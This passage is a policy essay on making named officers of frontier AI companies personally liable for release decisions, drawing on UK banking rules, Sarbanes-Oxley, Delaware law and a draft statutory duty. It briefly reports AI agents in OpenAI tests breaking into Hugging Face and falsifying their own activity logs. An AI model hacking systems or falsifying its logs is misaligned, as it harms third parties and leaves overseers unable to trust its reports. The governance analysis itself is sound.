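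In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety and no regular way of hearing about it. Managers ran safety checks, but that did not excuse the board from overseeing a risk so central to the business. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge ruled that officers owe a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility. Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, and any damages normally go to the company rather than to people outside it.

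Scott Kupor, a government adviser, has claimed that audits under the White House Accord expose directors to personal liability. The claim has some merit, because once an auditor has told the board committee that the company's controls are failing, the committee's members can't say that nobody warned them, and shareholders could use the auditor's report as evidence against them.

But the Accord itself creates no liability, and most such lawsuits would fail. Directors who read the report, discussed it and approved the release for stated reasons would rarely have acted in bad faith, even if they were badly wrong. Delaware courts are also reluctant to apply *Caremark* to business risks that don't involve breaking the law. A favourable audit would help the directors, because they are allowed to rely in good faith on experts. Delaware's rules don't govern the directors of SpaceX, which owns xAI,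 because SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

Kupor's claim is strongest when the auditor reports that a company is breaking its own safety framework and the directors deliberately do nothing. California's SB 53 can make that breach illegal, so the directors would be ignoring evidence that the company was breaking the law.

### The Online Safety Act's named managers

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 uses criminal law more selectively. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from an online platform, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for complying. If the company ignores the demand, lies or destroys documents, the named manager also commits an offence unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The most serious of these offences carry up to two years in prison.

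The Act also makes it an offence to disobey certain Ofcom orders to protect children, and an officer can be guilty if they consented to the breach or caused it by neglect. For both offences, Ofcom has already told the company what it must do, so the officer has had fair warning. But a manager who makes a dangerous decision before Ofcom has asked about it commits neither offence.

The table compares the five laws.

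| Law | Who answers | For what | Fault | Main sanctions | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers regime | The manager of the area | Breaches in that area | No reasonable steps | Fine or ban | Financial regulators |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Reports and controls | Knowledge, for the crime | Fine or prison | Securities regulator and federal prosecutors |
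| US food and drug law | Officers with power to prevent or correct the violation | Unsafe or mislabelled products | None, but powerlessness is a defence | Fine or prison | Federal prosecutors |
| Delaware company law | Directors and officers | Systems for reporting problems, and responses to warnings | Bad faith | Damages, paid to the company | Shareholders |
| UK Online Safety Act | The manager named to Ofcom | Answers to Ofcom's demands | No reasonable steps | Fine or prison | Ofcom, through the criminal courts |

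### Which officer

The duty should fall on someone with the power to stop the decision. British financial regulators took a similar view when they consulted on whether the senior managers regime needed a separate responsibility for AI. Noon (2026), in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*, writes that respondents opposed one. The regulators instead confirmed that the manager of a business area answers for any AI used there. The head of retail lending, for example, answers for AI used in lending decisions, even if nobody has changed that person's job description.

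David Geale of the FCA said individuals are "on the hook" when AI harms consumers, according to a January 2026 report by the House of Commons Treasury Committee (quoted by Aveni, a software company). It is less clear what those individuals have to do. The committee criticised the regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach (Ropes & Gray, a law firm, 2026) and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance it expects from senior managers for harm caused through AI (Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm). The FCA has promised examples of good and poor practice, but no new rules.

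The British approach makes sense for a bank, where most uses of AI belong to one part of the business. At a frontier developer, the people who train a model, secure it and sell it all affect its risks, and their managers could blame one another. An AI law should therefore make one named officer responsible for each important decision, or one officer responsible for all of them.

The law should not let a company name its head of safety as the responsible officer unless that person can stop a release. Otherwise, in the hypothetical case, the law would punish the person who tried to prevent the problem.

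### Which decisions, and how to record them

The duty should cover training, testing and internal use as well as releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the company to name a person for every consequential decision and to make a record before it acts. The record shows who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The company later adds what happened.

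An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary. If someone overrode a warning, the record would name them. The supervisor would keep the objectors' names private so that junior employees could object without being punished. The people who challenge a decision should also not depend on it for their pay or promotion.

The most useful part of the proposal is that the record must be written before the decision. A record written afterwards can show that managers heard an objection, but not that the objection could have changed anything. If OpenAI had needed a signed record before it resumed its tests on 7 July, someone would have had to sign a statement of what the company knew about the agents' behaviour. That person might still have resumed the tests, but we would know who made the decision and why.

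Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a register of AI agents. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. A separate system would record what each agent did, because the agents in OpenAI's tests had falsified their own activity logs.

Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could benefit if companies adopted it. The proposal would also produce many records, and a developer could bury an important one among hundreds of routine ones. A law could limit the full procedure to decisions that someone has objected to in writing and to activities that could affect systems outside the company.

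### What standard of fault

Tsetis would punish executives for releasing a system they know is seriously risky, underfunding their safety teams, ignoring warnings or hiding problems, but not for every failure. This standard is more lenient than the food and drug law he worked under, and easier to defend as fair. But a law that punished only knowing misconduct would give managers a reason not to read warnings.

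Liability without fault would remove that incentive. Slabe proposes a new criminal offence for companies, but he rejects liability without fault for it because American courts have largely confined such liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company's AI system had caused serious harm, whether the company had released it or only used it internally. The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. This burden would fall on the company because it holds the evidence.

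Making an individual prove their innocence is harder to justify, since they could lose their career and might no longer have access to the company's files. Britain's original legislation would have required senior managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016 before anyone had used it. An AI law could leave the burden of proof with the regulator but make proceeding without a decision record a separate breach, so that an officer would gain nothing by leaving no evidence.

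A "reasonable steps" standard is probably best for AI. It will be vague at first because the field has few settled practices, but some steps are already obvious. A competent officer who received the safety team's warning would read it, ask which tests were unfinished and what they might reveal, and get an independent opinion if the team and management still disagreed. Noon's advice to company boards suggests which failings a regulator would look for: AI systems with no named owner, lists of risks with nobody assigned to them, and regular reviews that leave no substantive minutes.

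### What sanction, and who enforces it

A personal penalty only works if the company can't pay it for the officer, so Britain's ban on paying or insuring these fines is worth copying. A Sarbanes-Oxley rule on executive pay is another useful model. If misconduct forces a listed company to correct its accounts, its chief executive and chief financial officer must return bonuses and profits on share sales from the year after the false accounts came out. Courts have applied this even to executives who took no part in the misconduct. An AI law could similarly take back any bonus for a launch that broke the safety rules.

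A ban from senior posts may worry a wealthy executive more than a fine would. But a founder with enough votes could keep running the company through other people, so the ban has to cover indirect control too.

Prison is a poor sanction for errors of judgement. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people with too much personal exposure will choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. An AI officer might hold back useful models, and good candidates might refuse the post. Some legislatures accept these risks. Slabe worked on Australian laws that can imprison officers for up to 25 years if negligence causes a death at work. For AI, reserving prison for lying to the regulator or hiding an objection would be safer, since an honest officer would not do either by mistake.

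The regulator should normally enforce the duty, because it can see the company's records before anyone is hurt. The alternatives are weaker because shareholders may have profited from the officer's decision and prosecutors must meet a much higher standard of proof. But officials who work with a company every day may be reluctant to accuse its leaders. An independent tribunal should therefore decide cases, and state attorneys general should be able to bring a case if the regulator has not acted within, say, six months.

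### Whether the Hawley-Murphy bill reaches officers

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Murphy said it would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". The provisions MeriTalk describes are narrower and would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

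None of these provisions names a chief executive, requires a company to designate a responsible officer, or makes anyone liable because of the post they hold. Hawley's account, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, is also about corporations and users. An executive could go to prison if they personally counted as an operator or developer, or under existing federal law if they helped the company commit the crime. But prosecutors would first have to establish what that person did. A duty on a named officer is meant to avoid that requirement, so Murphy's claim goes further than the bill.

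The bill would still fill a gap. Existing hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), and that is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agents were doing. OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it had no reason to know its agents could hack, because it was testing them for that ability when they broke into Hugging Face. But the bill would not cover the early release in the invented case unless the model later hacked someone.

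Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is trying to hold an executive personally responsible under existing law. According to Dickinson Wright, his lawsuit names Sam Altman as well as OpenAI and asks the court to stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Much of the argument may be about Altman's role, and a statute that assigned the decision to a named officer would settle much of that in advance.

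### A model duty for the early release

The following paragraph would put a duty on the person who approves the release in the invented case. It assumes a regulator exists and that the law defines a covered model by computing power or another measure that officials can check.

> The company must register a named officer with the regulator, who must be the most senior executive who decides whether to release a covered model. While a written safety objection is unresolved, the named officer must take reasonable steps to prevent the company from releasing the model, even as a preview, or using it extensively inside the company. An objection is resolved only when those who made it withdraw it in writing, or when the named officer signs an answer that a competent person in that post could give and sends the objection and answer to the regulator at least 30 days before the release or use begins.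 Anyone who overrules the named officer takes on this duty for that decision. If the regulator proves a breach to an independent tribunal, the tribunal may fine the person who committed it up to twice their yearly pay or four times their personal gain, whichever is greater, and ban them from running a frontier developer for up to ten years. The company may not pay the fine or insure the person against it. Anyone who knowingly conceals or falsifies an objection or an answer commits a crime.

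The company has to register "the most senior executive who decides" so that it can't give the duty to someone without power. If the chief executive usually leaves releases to a deputy but steps in to approve one, the sentence about overruling moves the duty for that release to the chief executive.

The phrase "reasonable steps" protects an officer who gave clear orders and checked on them, but whose staff secretly released the model anyway. The words "even as a preview" prevent the company from avoiding the duty by renaming the release, and the reference to internal use covers models that never go on sale. The regulator would need to define "extensively", perhaps by the number of users or the amount of computing power.

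The law also needs to define "written safety objection." It could count any written statement that a model is not ready, whatever the document is called, if it comes from the head of safety or from any three members of the safety team. Management could then not silence the team by appointing a compliant head or by asking for a list of suggestions instead of an objection. Requiring three members would prevent one employee from delaying every release. A 30-day delay would cost the developer about $164 million in sales, based on the earlier estimate for the new model.

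The objectors can withdraw their objection once their concerns have been met, and the law should punish anyone who threatens them into withdrawing it. If they don't withdraw it, the officer has to answer it. "A competitor is about to release its model" would not be an acceptable answer, because it has nothing to do with the unfinished tests. "The remaining tests concern a feature that we have switched off" might be, if the officer had evidence that customers could not switch it back on. The tribunal would judge the answer by what the officer knew or should have known when signing it, even if the release later caused no harm.

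In the invented case, an officer who received the warning on day 0 could sign an answer that day and release the model on day 30 at the earliest. The regulator would have those 30 days to read the warning and the answer, and to delay the release further if it had that power. If it didn't, the company could still release the model 60 days before the safety team was ready, but a named person would have signed the reasons.

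The fine depends on personal gain because pay can be a poor guide to what an executive stands to earn. A founder who owns 10 per cent of the company and would gain $200 million would face a fine of up to $800 million. If the probability of receiving the maximum fine is 0.3, the expected fine is $240 million, which is more than the gain. An officer with 0.1 per cent of the shares and yearly pay of $5 million would gain $2 million and face a maximum fine of $10 million. At the same probability, the expected fine is $3 million, which is also more than the gain.

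A 30-day wait would be too long for decisions during training or testing, when staff may have to act within minutes. The law could instead require the company to pause the activity as soon as someone raises a serious objection, and to restart it only after the named officer signs an answer.

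## Judging whether personal duties change what officers do

Britain has held senior bankers personally accountable since 2016, and American chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts since 2002. Research on both regimes suggests that personal duties change how officers prepare and record their decisions. There is much less evidence that the decisions improve, and the best of it comes from nineteenth-century New England banks.

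### What bankers told their regulator

The largest study of the British regime is the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The PRA surveyed a sample of 140 firms. Of the 117 senior managers who answered, 94 per cent said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better, as did 96 per cent of the 119 firms that answered. Around 70 per cent of the PRA's own supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

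Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the survey covered less than a tenth of some 1,500 firms. A bigger problem is that the PRA, which supervises these firms, ran the survey. Few managers would tell their supervisor that its main reform had achieved nothing, and the PRA advises caution for that reason. The survey also collected opinions about behaviour and did not compare these firms with similar ones outside the regime.

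The PRA cites a more independent figure from the Banking Standards Board, an industry body that surveys bank staff every year. In 2019, 66 per cent of employees agreed that their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, up from 58 per cent in 2016. This is better evidence because employees were judging their bosses rather than themselves. But the survey reached a wider range of staff over time, and banks had other reasons to improve in those years.

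For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in the industry. Some described more conscientious decisions and clearer records, while others described managers who called in lawyers and avoided risks to protect themselves. Both accounts are probably true, since a record that explains a decision can also protect its author. Jones reports that the trade body UK Finance surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and also found that banks had become more cautious about risk. A legislature would want more caution from a developer considering an early release, but none of these studies can show whether bankers became cautious about the right things.

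### How often regulators act

The FCA, which polices financial firms' conduct, opened only 34 investigations and imposed one fine in the regime's first four and a half years, according to Money Age's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. The PRA investigated 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020, and most of the cases it completed concerned older rules.

The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) obtained later figures through a freedom of information request. The FCA opened 12 cases against senior managers in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in the first ten months of 2024. Since 2022 it had taken action in two cases and closed at least 28 without action. The 101 FCA investigations that ended between November 2024 and July 2025 lasted 62 months on average, according to Ashurst, another law firm. At that pace, a ruling on an AI officer's decision would come several generations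 of models later, too late to influence the next one.

A low number of enforcement cases doesn't show whether the regime works. Regulators would punish nobody if fear of a penalty made every manager behave well, but also if they never looked for misconduct. Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed about which explanation was closer to the truth. The journal version of their study, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), concludes that the lack of enforcement matters little except for the signal it sends.

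Firms' own reports are more revealing. A firm must tell the PRA when it disciplines a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. Firms with about 7,850 senior posts between them sent 16 such reports in about four and a half years, or roughly one a year for every 2,200 posts. Either senior managers almost never broke the rules, or firms dealt with misconduct in ways they didn't have to report.

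### Jes Staley and Carlos Abarca

The regulators have penalised Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, twice. In the first case, in 2018, the two regulators fined him £642,430 in total for trying to identify the author of anonymous letters criticising a Barclays employee. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, but he kept his job.

In the second case, Staley approved a 2019 letter in which Barclays told the FCA that he had no close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley had described Epstein in emails as one of his "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA (2025). In June 2025 a tribunal upheld Staley's ban from senior posts in finance, and the judge found that he had acted without integrity (The Irish Times' *Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links* (2025)).

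The tribunal cut his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million because Barclays had since decided to withhold deferred shares, as CMS's *Upper Tribunal Decision/FCA* (2025) explains. Barclays had announced in 2023 that he would lose £17.8 million in bonuses and share awards, about 16 times the final fine. Barclays therefore imposed most of the financial penalty, which it could do only because it hadn't yet paid him.

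Carlos Abarca's case, unlike either of Staley's, was about how well he managed a risky project. He was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, locking many customers out of their accounts, and TSB didn't return to normal until December. The bank paid £32.7 million in compensation and £48.65 million in fines.

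In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. It found he had not taken reasonable steps to supervise the supplier that built the system. The supplier had written to say it was ready, but part of the letter only described what its subcontractors expected to achieve, and Abarca had not questioned the letter enough. Neither regulator announced a penalty for TSB's chief executive.

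Abarca's case is a useful precedent for AI because the PRA penalised him for accepting an assurance without looking at the evidence behind it. An officer who released a model because a supplier or a deputy had called it safe could fail in the same way. But his fine was under 0.2 per cent of the bank's, and it came five years after the failure. The case shows that a regulator can prove that a named manager was careless, but not whether other managers now question their suppliers harder.

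### Lighter rules from 2027

The government began consulting on a lighter regime in July 2025, and the regulators made their first changes in April 2026 as part of a plan to halve the regime's burden on firms (FCA (2026)). On 22 October they proposed much larger changes, which would abolish the yearly certification of less senior staff (about 139,000 people) and let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. The FCA estimates that firms' yearly compliance costs of £434.5 million would fall by about 53 per cent (Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026)).

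Chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs would still need approval, and the PRA would receive about 43 per cent fewer applications. The consultations close on 22 January 2027, and the regulators hope to publish final rules by 30 June (The Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026)). Managers appointed by notification would keep the same personal duties as those who need approval.

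The regulators acknowledge that a lighter burden may bring more risk, according to The National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026). Their proposals are still mildly encouraging for anyone designing a similar duty for AI, because after ten years' experience the regulators want to drop much of the paperwork but keep the personal duty. This is the judgement of officials who built the regime and work under a government that wants growth, so it is weaker evidence than a measured effect would be.

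### Signatures on American accounts

Accounting researchers have better data, because thousands of American companies publish comparable figures. Gerald Lobo and Jian Zhou (2006) compared accounts from before and after chief executives had to certify them. Companies' accounting became more conservative after the change, with less use of estimates that raise reported profit and losses recognised more quickly than gains.

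Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that manipulation through accounting estimates rose steadily from 1987 until Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, then fell. But companies increasingly changed how they operated to reach profit targets, such as by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These methods can cost shareholders more than an overly favorable estimate would, and an executive who uses them can still sign the accounts truthfully. An AI company officer who has to certify that a model passed its safety tests could similarly choose easier tests.

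The improvement in accounting is hard to attribute to the signatures, because the same Act also created a new body to inspect auditors and made companies assess their internal controls, and executives had just watched Enron collapse. All large listed companies came under the rules at about the same time, so researchers have no good comparison group.

The criminal penalty for false certification has a disappointing record. Richard Scrushy, who founded and ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for it. The company had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified against him. Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and in June 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. One of the finance chiefs, Weston Smith, had admitted false certification among other crimes and received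 27 months in prison.

Prosecutors have rarely used the certification offence since, and usually charge executives with ordinary fraud. The acquittal shows how hard it is to prove what a chief executive knew, though one case can't show that the law fails to deter. In 2009 a civil judge, who needed less proof than a criminal jury, found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay HealthSouth about $2.9 billion.

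### Bankers who could lose their wives' property

The most convincing evidence that personal liability changes decisions comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), a study of New England banks between 1867 and 1880 by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran. A banker whose bank failed could lose his personal wealth, including property his wife had brought to the marriage. New state laws protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married after the laws changed.

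Two otherwise similar bankers could therefore have very different amounts to lose, depending on when they had married. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more and were more likely to break lending rules and to keep renewing bad loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest where the wife had brought a lot of property into the marriage.

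The study is good evidence that managers take fewer risks when their own property is at stake, because liability depended on wedding dates, which are about as close to random assignment as we are likely to find in historical data. It does not show how well a fine for breaking a safety duty would work, since these men stood to lose money automatically when the bank failed, without a regulator having to prove anything.

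### Naming someone who cannot say no

When the British regime began, some powerful bankers played down their importance to stay outside it, according to Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in*. An AI company could do the same by registering a "head of release" who only carries out the chief executive's plans. Outsiders might notice that the company announces launch dates before this officer has signed anything, or that the officer has never delayed a release.

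Besides placing the duty on whoever actually makes the decisions, a law could require the evidence Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for: that someone has used the power to stop, or has tested it while an independent observer watched. A regulator could ask the named officer to halt a model in a drill and see whether the engineers obey without calling someone else.

### When the company pays

*Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, reports only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies paid damages or settlements with their own money. Enron and WorldCom were among them. Insurance or the company paid in nearly all other cases. The figure understates the risk to executives, who are usually more involved in wrongdoing than outside directors, but it suggests that the threat of shareholder lawsuits is fairly weak.

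An AI law that copies Britain's ban on paying or insuring a manager's fine should also ban disguised repayments, such as a special bonus the following year, which a regulator could find in the company's pay records. The company should still be able to pay for the officer's legal defence, because otherwise only rich people could afford the job. The law could also require developers to defer part of senior pay for several years. Staley lost deferred pay worth far more than his fine, and nobody had to recover it from him because it had not yet been paid.

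### Defensive records and hidden warnings

An officer who fears blame may produce longer documents without making better decisions. The signs are that the files always support the conclusion management wanted, lawyers are copied on every message, and objections all get the same standard reply.

Judging officers by their process rather than the outcome is fair to careful people, but it also rewards anyone who can make a poor process look good on paper. A reviewer should therefore pick a few decisions and ask the people who objected whether the answers they received dealt with their concerns. The number of decisions changed after a challenge is a weaker guide, because a company could inflate it with trivial objections.

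A worse possibility is that subordinates stop telling the officer about problems. This protects the officer if the law punishes only what the officer knew, and Scrushy's defence depended on not knowing. Staley's attempt to find out who wrote the letter also gave Barclays staff a reason to keep quiet. Investigators can compare what engineers wrote to one another with what reached the named officer, and measure how long warnings took to arrive.

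A should-have-known standard removes this defence, and copying each safety objection to an outside body makes warnings harder to hide, but employees also need protection. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the whole factory and nobody may punish them for it. A developer could give its safety staff the same right to stop a test or launch, and the law could make retaliation a separate breach by the officer.

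### Whether good people refuse the job

Cautious people may turn down a post that could end their career, leaving it to people who worry less. So far the British evidence is reassuring. Hickman and Brener found that the regime had little general effect on recruitment, though it put off some candidates for non-executive posts. Their interviews did not support reports of candidates demanding "danger money". Most firms told the PRA that they could still hire the people they needed.

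Some of the PRA's respondents did have trouble recruiting people from technology, who were in high demand and didn't know the regime. This exception matters because AI developers recruit from the same group. These studies also count only the people who took the jobs, so they provide little evidence about those who never applied. A regulator could watch for repeated vacancies, short tenures and lawyers repeatedly filling posts that need engineers. A clear list of responsibilities and a reasonable-steps standard should help recruitment, since candidates can then see what would protect them.

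### Petrin's case for holding the company responsible

Personal duties are hardest to enforce when no single person caused the failure. The Hugging Face break-in followed from separate choices about training, testing and incident response, so a prosecutor might find that each person made only a small mistake.

Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, expects this to become common. Company liability traditionally starts with a wrongful act by a person, such as an employee's carelessness, which the law attributes to the company. As AI systems act more independently and become harder to understand, courts will struggle to find that wrongful act. The problem is worse for rules that require knowledge or intent, because a system may cause harm that nobody intended or foresaw.

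Petrin proposes judging the company as a whole against an objective standard of care. Some American courts already attribute the combined acts or knowledge of several employees to the company. He prefers this approach to making AI systems legal persons, which might shield the people behind them, and to imposing liability without fault for all AI, because the risks vary too much between uses. Managers would be accountable mainly for having suitable systems and controls in place. He argues that their personal fault will play only a marginal role in the long run.

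He does not think the law has reached that point. He writes that harm from AI can still usually be traced to a company's failures in design, testing or supervision, and that true gaps in liability are probably rare. Courts also still expect human judgement from directors. In 2026 an Australian judge said that AI summaries could help directors understand their papers but could not replace their own reading and judgement.

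The opposing view is that only people can be deterred, so a fine changes a company's conduct only if somebody inside fears the result. Companies can create that fear by threatening to dismiss staff or cut their pay. But Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed in 1993 that this has a limit, because the harm an employee can cause may be much greater than any penalty the company can impose. The state can impose harsher penalties, such as prison. A company is also badly placed to discipline the person who controls it.

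Petrin is persuasive about accidents that build up from many small choices, but less so about the early release in the invented case. There, managers read a warning and decided to go ahead, and no autonomous system made that decision for them. Assigning a duty in advance also avoids some of the difficulty he describes, because the regulator only has to examine what the named officer did about a known objection, not trace the harm back through the model.

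The two views overlap on what managers should do, since a manager who builds good controls has taken many of the reasonable steps that British law requires. They differ on who should pay when the controls are bad. When no single person caused a failure, the company should pay whether or not anyone can identify a culpable officer, because otherwise its best defence could be that no guilty individual can be found.

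### Can a penalty outweigh a founder's shares?

The reasoning about expected fines also applies to a person, with two additions:

p × (F + C) + q × J

F is the fine, C is what the officer loses from a ruined career, and p is the chance that the regulator proves a breach. J is the sum the officer would pay to avoid prison, and q is the chance of a prison sentence.

The salaried officer in the invented case earns $5 million a year and would gain $2 million from the early release. Suppose a ten-year ban would force this person into work paying $1 million a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the lost pay is worth about $25 million today. The model duty's $10 million fine brings the total penalty to about $35 million. If p is 0.3, the expected penalty is about $10 million, five times the gain. It would exceed the gain at any p above about 6 per cent. Most of the penalty comes from the ban,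 so the ban should be hard to avoid.

A founder with 10 per cent of the company, by contrast, has shares worth $30 billion, and the early release would add $200 million to their value. The expected cost of the same $35 million penalty would be about 5 per cent of that gain. Even the model duty's fine of four times the gain would be too small if p fell below 0.25. If investors thought the release had put the company ahead for good, the company's value might rise by 5 per cent, making the founder $1.5 billion richer. The fine under the model duty would then be $6 billion, and the founder's lawyers would argue that most of the rise had nothing to do with the release.

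Prison is the one penalty that does not become trivial as wealth grows. If the founder would give up 5 per cent of those shares, or $1.5 billion, to avoid two years in prison, the threat would outweigh a $200 million gain as long as q were above about 13 per cent. Nobody knows how much a real founder would give up, and the need for proof beyond reasonable doubt keeps q low. If the law reserves prison for lying and concealment, it will mainly discourage a founder from hiding the safety team's warning, because a founder who openly overrides the warning would face only the fine and the ban.

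Some founders may not be making this calculation. A founder who believes that a rival winning would be a disaster for the world might accept a very large personal loss to release first, and only someone with the power to halt the release could prevent it.

A personal duty can still restrain a founder indirectly, because the founder relies on other people. A salaried officer who stands to lose $35 million has good reason not to sign an inadequate answer to the safety team. The founder could dismiss that officer and look for a replacement, but each refusal would leave a record. If nobody else would sign the answer, the founder would have to sign it personally.

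## Combining the five tools in one regime

An officer's personal duty gives nobody else the power to stop a release, so a founder who signs the answer to the safety team can still release the model. Each of the other four tools leaves a different gap.

| Tool | Before or after harm? | Who learns of the problem? | Who can stop the decision? | Who bears the cost? | How can a company evade it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
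| Voluntary standard | Before | The board, if the text requires it | The company | Mostly nobody | Amend the text |
| Regulator | Before, if it has the information | Officials | Officials | The company, in lost sales | Stay outside the law's scope |
| Company fine | After, though the threat works earlier | Investigators | Nobody | Shareholders | Hide the breach, or treat the fine as an expense |
| Independent auditor | Either, depending on the contract | The auditor and whoever gets the report | Nobody, unless the auditor has a temporary hold | The company, in fees | Limit access, or pick a lenient auditor |
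| Named officer | Duty before, penalty after | The officer | The officer | The officer | Name someone without power |

### How the tools help one another

Audits make fines more effective by raising the chance of detection. In the earlier calculation, the authorities had a 60 per cent chance of learning about the warning and about a 30 per cent chance overall of imposing a fine, so the fine had to exceed $6.7 billion to cancel a $2 billion gain. If an auditor who receives every safety objection raised the chance of learning about the warning to 95 per cent, the overall chance would rise to about 47 per cent, and a fine of $4.3 billion would be enough.

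Someone at the company also needs to be responsible for answering the audit report. Under the FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a senior member of the IVO would sign both the assessment and the later opinion on the company's remedies, but nobody at the company would have to sign its plan for fixing the faults. A combined regime could require a named officer to sign that plan, so that the officer could not later say the report had gone to another department.

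Auditors can usually report a danger but not act on it, so they need a regulator who can. The regulator also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, with the government approving its standards. The FRONTIER Act would give a similar job to the Under Secretary, who could order a second assessment to see whether it reproduced the first one's findings. Ordering some of these second assessments at random would copy the repeat measurements in the Gujarat experiment.

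All of these tools need a standard. Without one, auditors can apply only their own opinions, officers can't tell which steps are reasonable, and companies can dispute every fine. Auditors and officials should improve the standard as they learn. The Under Secretary would have to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year, by which time there should be incident reports and IVO findings to learn from.

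### How they can undermine one another

An officer who faces a ban has a reason to hold sensitive discussions through lawyers. METR's agreement with Anthropic excludes legally privileged information, so a duty meant to make officers careful could reduce the information an auditor can see.

American aviation handles a similar problem by having one agency learn from reports and another punish violations. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. An AI law could treat honest mistakes the same way and still punish an officer who hid an objection.

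Employees who report incidents also need protection. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has none. It would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but a company could still dismiss an employee it suspected of reporting one.

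A federal law can also do damage by displacing stronger state rules (preemption). The July text would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets in its summary. The bar would take effect on enactment, but developers would then have up to a year to publish the framework the federal law requires. If courts read the clause as its sponsors do, a developer could spend most of that year with no legal duty to have a framework.

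In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Washington Examiner).

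The industry's case for one national rule is that state laws can conflict and that complying with them all hurts small companies most. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, made this argument at a December debate described in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The argument is good for consumer laws that reach thousands of businesses, but much weaker for the largest frontier developers, which can afford to comply with three similar state laws.

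Lori Trahan's November outline would make federal rules a minimum rather than a maximum, so more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. The answer could be unclear if, for example, a state required less testing than Congress but more publication. Congress could avoid some disputes by listing the state laws that survive and displacing others only when the matching federal duty begins.

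### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for certification

Legislatures can also reward companies for accepting oversight. Some states offer legal protection to companies that follow practices such as NIST's framework, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*. Since that framework has no pass mark, a company might qualify for the protection with little more than paperwork.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out the most developed version of this trade. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over harm caused by customers who misused their models.

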